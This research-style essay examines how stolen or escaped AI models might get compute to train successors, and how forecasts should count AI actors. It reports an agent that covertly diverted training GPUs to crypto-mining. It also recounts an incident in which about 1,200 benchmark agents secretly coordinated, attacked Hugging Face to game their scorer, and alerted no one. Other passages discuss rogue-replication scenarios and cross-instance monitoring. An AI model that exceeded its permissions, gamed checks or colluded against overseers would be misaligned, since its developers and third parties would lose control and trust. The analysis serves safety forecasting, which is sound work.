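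If a state or another company obtained the weights of a leading closed model, it could skip the most expensive part of development and immediately fine-tune the model, distil it or train it further with RL. It would start from better weights than any open model offers.

Pretraining a successor from scratch would depend on how many chips the host had. According to Epoch AI, the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A state with 1 per cent of them could complete Grok 4's final training run in about three months. If experiments brought the total compute to ten times that of the final run, as they did for OpenAI in 2024, the whole effort would take two and a half years. The stolen model could shorten this by doing research for its host, but its weights don't include the developer's training data or records of what had failed.

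A host with enough chips could therefore train any of the four kinds of successor. The AI would still need the host's permission to use those chips, as it did at the company it came from, and the host would probably want a successor aligned to the host. The AI's influence over the successor's goals would depend on how much of the work the host delegated and how well the host could check the results. A host that had never studied the model might be worse at checking than the original developer.

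The weights might not stay with one host either. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is an alternative version of *AI 2027* in which China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2, and the US and Chinese governments both use it for cyberwarfare. Within a month, leaked copies are for sale to anyone with enough compute to run them. OpenBrain's competitors also get the model, which cuts OpenBrain's lead to two months and gives it less reason to keep Agent-2 secret.

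### A copy that nobody has allowed to run

An AI running without permission would have to keep itself running before it could train a successor. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on the individual skills this would require, and their success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The tests used simplified settings, and the institute cautioned that models that pass them would be unlikely to manage the whole process in real conditions.

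AI systems have since improved at a related skill, breaking into computers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. An AI with this skill has more ways to obtain compute than one that has to pay for it, though this wasn't a test of self-replication.

In at least one documented case, an AI agent took chips for its own use. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent that its developers trained with RL on Alibaba's cloud. During training, the agent diverted some of the graphics chips reserved for the project to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks didn't require it. The developers don't give the amount, but they say the mining took compute away from training and raised their costs.

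The researchers learned of the agent's behaviour from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which reported suspicious traffic from their training servers. At first they suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, each time when the agent was using tools and running code. This is fairly good evidence that the agent was responsible, but there is little evidence about why it did this. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour a side effect of RL. The agent used the chips to mine cryptocurrency, not to train anything, and the firewall still detected the activity even though it wasn't designed to monitor AI misbehaviour.

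Ånestrand imagines what might happen if such behaviour became common. In his scenario, developers release the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026, and some users set copies loose with money and instructions to multiply. By November 2026, about 100,000 instances are running outside human control. About 70 per cent try to earn money, 20 per cent work on cyberwarfare, 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals and 3 per cent have destructive ones. By April 2027, there are about a million instances.

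As of November 2026, there is no public sign of such a population. In 2024, when models were much weaker, METR found no decisive barrier to AIs multiplying on a large scale if nobody made a concerted effort to stop them.

Even 100,000 instances would have trouble training a successor. If each had one H100, they would have enough chips to complete Grok 4's training run in 145 days. But renting those chips would cost $4.8 million a day, and the instances would have to stop earning money while they trained. They would also have to agree on what to train, although different people had released them for different purposes. In Ånestrand's scenario, the AIs can improve themselves only by fine-tuning and by writing better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. Experts in the story reassure the public that these AIs have too little compute for anything more.

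A copy running without permission could therefore probably afford to fine-tune itself or distil a small model, and it could do some RL if it kept a few hundred chips for long enough. If it lost some of those chips, the run could continue, because the methods behind Covenant-72B allow participants to drop out and others to replace them. The run would end if the copy lost all the chips at once or could no longer pay for them.

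### Money, hosts and better methods

An outside AI might be able to catch up because some training runs have become cheap. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips for Kimi K2.5's training run would cost about $8 million. Even if experiments made the whole project ten times as expensive, a successful business, legal or illegal, could afford it. If each of the million instances in Ånestrand's scenario made a dollar a day after paying for its own chips, together they would earn $365 million a year. That would rent about 20,000 H100s, enough to complete Grok 4's training run in just under two years.

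It is unclear whether governments could stop an AI from spending such money on chips. Many companies rent out machines with eight chips each, and checking every customer would be difficult. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments make cloud providers verify their customers' identities, but the more capable AIs mostly get past the checks by hacking, deceiving or paying people. A few countries in the scenario welcome the extra labour. A willing state could offer an AI many chips in one place and protection from being shut down. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 looks for such hosts, but those it finds have too few chips to keep up with the United States.

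Better methods might matter more than either money or a host. Ånestrand's *What if Agent 4 breaks out* compares stories about escaped AIs, whose outcomes depend heavily on what each story assumes about compute. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI takes over a billion devices and trains a much stronger version of itself. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, the escaped copies leave most of the work of improving the AI to the copy still at the company, which has the chips. *AI and Leviathan* assumes that progress takes huge amounts of compute, so Ånestrand infers that rogue AIs in that world couldn't improve very fast.

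For his own story, he considers having Agent-4 escape in October 2027, keep a low profile and build Agent-5 outside OpenBrain. This is easier because he assumes that Agent-4 has probably begun work on Agent-5 before it leaves, and that Agent-5 is much smaller than Agent-4, as in *AI 2027*. An AI that escaped after finding a far more efficient design might need few chips to use it. One that escaped earlier would have to find the design with whatever compute it could get, while its former company kept searching with much more compute.

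The cheap runs also help less than their price suggests, because a successor has to be better than the AI that trains it. An escaped model as capable as GPT-5.5 would gain nothing by repeating Kimi K2.5's training, since the resulting model would score 10 points lower than the escaped one. It would do better to continue RL on its own weights, which it could begin with a few hundred chips. But RL may come to need far more compute, as it did for Grok 4, and an escaped AI might soon need a large data centre for it too.

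## What is lost when each AI system is treated as a single actor?

An AI copy that escaped from a company would have the same weights as the copies it left behind. The company could use its remaining copies to train a successor, but the escaped copy mostly couldn't train one. Calling all of them "the AI" hides this difference. Forecasts often make this single-actor assumption, treating all instances of a system as one. Veld's diagrams, for example, have one box per AI.

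### What "the AI" can refer to

The terms "AI model" and "AI system" have no settled meaning, even in technical writing. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a literature review, found seven definitions of the first and 32 of the second. In one account it quotes, a model consists of weights and an architecture, while a system also includes other settings. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes between the abstract model, one execution of it, a conversation, and the scaffold around the model. It points out that people feel they can recognise Claude without having decided which of these they are talking to.

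Someone asking which AI shapes a successor does have to decide. The table shows five things that "the AI" could mean.

| Level | Can it hold goals? | Can it have access to compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only as tendencies that appear when somebody runs them | No, they are a file |
| Model version, such as Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, if its instances pursue the same goal whatever their instructions | Only through its instances, though a company may reserve chips for it |
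| Instance with its instructions | Yes, while it runs | Yes, if it has an account and a budget |
| Group of instances | Yes, if its members settle on a goal or follow a coordinator | Yes, by combining what its members have |
| A company's whole system, including its staff | Yes, though its parts may disagree | Yes, and far more than any instance |

The model version is the hardest case. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a published dialogue, distinguishes two ways for a system to be goal-directed. It might work capably towards one fixed goal in every context, or it might be able to work capably towards goals while the context determines which goal it has, if any. A thousand instances of a system with a fixed goal would all share that goal, whatever their instructions. If the goal depends on context, the instance is the smallest unit that can be said to have one.

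A successor that is a fine-tuned copy probably inherits a goal that is fixed in its predecessor's weights, but not one that came only from an instance's instructions. To pass on that kind of goal, the instance would have to train it into the successor or get it into the successor's instructions. The self-concept experiments point to a further complication, because a model's attitude to its successor changed with what it had learned to call "I".

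Groups are also difficult because their members may run on different weights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, includes a story with some agents based on Claude and others based on Qwen. It asks whether the Qwen agents are separate actors because another company made their model, or whether all the agents work together closely enough to count as one.

### What the assumption hides

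Instances of one model can work towards opposite ends while each does what its user asked. If both sides in a lawsuit use the same model, one instance looks for weaknesses in the arguments that the other is drafting. A forecaster who treats the model as a single actor therefore can't sensibly assign it a goal in the lawsuit.

Most instances answer customers and can't start a training run, so a company might double the number of these instances without changing its AI's influence on the next model. Even among research agents, permission to start a large job may be rare. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many agents on its main internal platform can launch training.

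A forecast that follows "the company's AI" through several versions shows a single actor growing steadily more powerful. But each old version loses its chips when the new one takes over. If the two have different goals, the handover is a loss for the old version, which is the danger Salib describes. The two may also run side by side for a while, with the older one monitoring the newer, and whether that monitoring works depends on their being separate actors.

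Treating an AI system as a single actor also hides the work its instances must do to coordinate. Suppose 10,000 instances each post one 100-token message an hour and read all the messages. Each instance would read about a million tokens an hour, and the whole group would read 10 billion. A group this large would have to divide up the work, summarise messages or follow coordinators, all of which can introduce errors. The problem grows with the number of instances. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade lasted another ten years, effective compute would grow 10 billion-fold. In principle, that is enough to replace each instance running today with more instances than there are people. They also treat large collectives of agents as one possible route to superintelligence, in which case the most capable AI would be a group from the start.

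Treating each AI system as a single actor also leaves out the people who divide the compute. Two teams at one company can use the same model and compete for the same chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, struggled to get chips. If that team and a product team had both relied on research agents with the same weights, the two teams' agents would have had very different chances of running an experiment.

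### Millions of AIs, or one to four?

AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Thomas Kwa's account of playing in one led to an exchange about how many AI actors such a game needs. In his game, China was competent and very worried about AI takeover, while the other human players acted roughly as they expected their parties to act in reality. The AI player drew the AIs' goals from a range that included aligned and misaligned ones, and the AIs won easily.

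The game didn't always treat a model as one actor. AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict, even though one player controlled them all. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt. The players couldn't tell from the AI's weights alone whose side it was on.

One reader thought the game still had far too few actors. The reader expects many of a future AI's goals to come from its system prompt and scaffolding, as they do today, while training mostly limits how the AI pursues them. There would then be thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, even if they all ran on the same weights. Giving one to four AIs different prompts would capture very little of that variety.

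Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the game did include thousands or millions of AI factions, but with very unequal amounts of compute. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt, or a few variants designed to work together. These AIs made up 20 per cent of the AI population at first and a bit over half at one point. The top five factions held about 90 per cent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. He considers it reasonable, as a first approximation, to model one to four AI factions, plus many minor ones that can cause trouble and shout warnings but have little power.

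The 90 per cent figure comes from that game, and nobody has measured the real one. For comparison, Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 11 per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and many of those chips served customers whose instructions had nothing to do with OpenAI's plans. The game also included a phase in which the public could use the most advanced AIs. According to another reply in the exchange, those AIs didn't change the outcome much but could have if there had been a pause.

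The two sides differ partly because the reader counts goals, while Kokotajlo weights them by the resources behind them. His method is better for judging which AIs can train successors, since an AI without chips can't train anything. But it works only if all the instances he puts in a faction would act together. He infers this from their shared system prompt, and in a game the organisers can decide that it is true.

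### 1,200 agents on a message board

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about real instances. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each had its own task and a limited budget. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

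Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Sharing weights doesn't explain which agents took part. About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of one internal research model, and about 5 per cent were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Most of the agents that OpenAI had launched were not in the group. If OpenAI had launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 per cent of them.

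The agents on the board often shared the problem of having an impossible task. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks cannot be completed as specified, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with such tasks. They wanted to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

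Once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. Wijk and colleagues had an AI label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
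| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack would help with their own tasks, and relatively few joined because another agent told them to. In that case, the group looks like a coalition whose members had separate tasks but needed the same thing for a few days.

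Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another continued but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third also continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". No agent alerted a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered doing so.

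### How well did the agents coordinate?

Compute helped determine which agents led. The agent that started the board was running low on budget when a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so it handed over its notes. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to the newcomer. Other agents took over as the main coordinators once the attack on Hugging Face began.

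The agents developed rules for working together. They appointed owners for shared resources and let one another veto risky steps. These rules sometimes worked well. An agent that wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset asked the board first, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan and went ahead when none came. One agent complained that someone had overwritten shared work that it had asked everyone to leave alone. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague and triggered an action. At least 19 agents eventually published cryptographic keys so that they could prove who had written a message, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

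Even reading the board became a burden as its main list of entries grew to 14 megabytes. One agent responded by creating a separate mailbox for itself and announcing it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first mailbox, and this time the idea spread.

The agents' own tasks sometimes conflicted with the group's plans, which led them to bargain in ways a single actor would have no reason to. Some experiments would almost certainly make the agent that ran them fail its task, so coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left or no hope of passing. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. It appears to have run the experiment after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The agent that had first proposed a way to observe the scorer cancelled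 its attempt minutes before submitting its work, because it didn't think the information was worth the risk to its task.

But agents also often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. This may partly reflect training, since an OpenAI researcher said the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. Other models might cooperate less.

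The agents also shared a false belief. Within hours they had found a shortcut to the correct answer for any task, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. They could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, the group spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't have. More instances don't necessarily bring more independent judgement, as Bowkis and colleagues warn about automated alignment research.

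The group never controlled the chips that its members ran on. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, the 11 agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped. The investigators believe that some outside process ended the runs. The attack soon wound down. The agents had gained access to other companies' machines without permission, but that access didn't keep them running.

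Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. Still, agents with separate tasks had formed a large bloc within three days, against their developer's intentions. That supports Kokotajlo's view that a few factions can be a fair approximation, but not drawing those factions around models or companies, because this bloc contained two models and only a small part of the agents that OpenAI had launched. The bloc's projects were also about passing a test. It is unknown whether instances would unite as readily over a successor's goals, where they might have less in common.

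### Which of 10,000 instances shape the successor?

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them to run 10,000 instances of one model. Of these, 9,000 serve customers and 950 do research but cannot start training jobs. The other 50 can, and they share a standing allowance of 20,000 chips for experiments. The remaining 60,000 chips are for the successor's final training run, which a staff committee has to approve.

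| Who | Share of copies | Share of compute used or directed | What they can launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 customer instances | 90% | 18% | Nothing |
| 950 research instances | 9.5% | 1.9% | Nothing |
| 50 instances with launch rights | 0.5% | 20.1% | Experiments |
| The committee | None | 60% | The final run |

The customer instances seem to matter most if we count copies, although they may have influence only through conversations that the company later uses as training data. If we count compute, the committee seems to matter most. If we count launch rights among the instances, it is the 50 instances with those rights, which start every experiment but are only one in 200 copies.

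Launch rights are probably the best of the three for finding the instances that matter, but they miss the influence of advice. Suppose the committee has no independent view half the time and does whatever the 50 recommend. Of the 80,000 chips for experiments and training, the 50 decide how to use 20,000 directly and, on average, another 30,000 through their recommendations. That gives them 62.5 per cent of the total without any change in their formal rights. The 950 may have influence too, if the 50 rely on their analysis.

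Whether the 50 count as one actor depends on where their goals come from. Suppose 1 per cent of all instances want a successor with goals that the company doesn't intend, because of something in their individual instructions or context. If these instances are spread at random, the chance that the 50 include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39

The company can protect itself by having a second instance approve each job. For any given job, the chance that both the proposing instance and the approving instance have the unwanted goal is about 1 in 10,000.

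Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the unwanted goal is fixed in the weights, so either all 50 instances have it or none do. The chance that both the proposer and the approver have it is 1 in 100, the same as for the proposer alone, so the second approval adds no protection. A forecast that assumes a single actor always gets this result, while one that treats every instance as independent always gets the first result and may be far too optimistic about copies checking one another's work.

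The Hugging Face agents didn't fit either case neatly. They began separately, but most of them joined the same project because of the messages they exchanged. If the 50 instances can write to one another, a company shouldn't assume they will stay independent just because they have different instructions.

### When the simplification is safe

Treating an AI system as a single actor does little harm when the question is about totals. To estimate how fast a company's AI software will improve, a forecaster needs to know how much research labour and compute the company has. It hardly matters whether instances of the system would agree about anything beyond their assigned work.

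Treating an AI system as a single actor requires stronger conditions when the question is whose goals a successor will have. The instances that can influence the successor must have the same relevant goal, either because it is fixed in their weights or because one party writes all their instructions. They must also be able to act on that goal together, which requires communication unless each would choose the same action without it. Whoever allocates the chips must not be divided into camps that favour different instances. And the forecast can treat successive versions as the same actor only if there is good reason to think that the goals carry over.

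Agent-4 in *AI 2027* meets most of these conditions inside OpenBrain, but only until the company cuts off the memory that its copies share. The copies acted as one partly because of how the company had connected them. The single-actor assumption fits much less well once users around the world run copies for their own purposes, as in Ånestrand's scenario.

A forecast can relax the single-actor assumption without tracking millions of AIs by dividing each model's instances into a few groups with similar instructions and permissions, such as customer instances, research agents, instances with launch rights and copies outside the company. For each group, the forecaster would estimate how much compute it runs on, the largest job it can start without approval, and who could stop it. *How to Count AIs* uses the term "thin" identity for the link between an AI's actions and the people it acts for.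 Recording that link for every training job would give forecasters better data on launch rights than counting copies.

The forecaster could then vary how often the groups act together, from never to always. If the successor ends up with the same goals either way, the single-actor assumption was harmless. If an AI takeover happens only when the copies that monitor training cooperate with the copies that run it, the forecaster should estimate how likely that cooperation is. A tabletop exercise could explore this by giving several players the same model but different instructions and budgets, and requiring them to spend part of their budget to coordinate. Kokotajlo has invited the reader who wanted more actors to join a game and design a variant.
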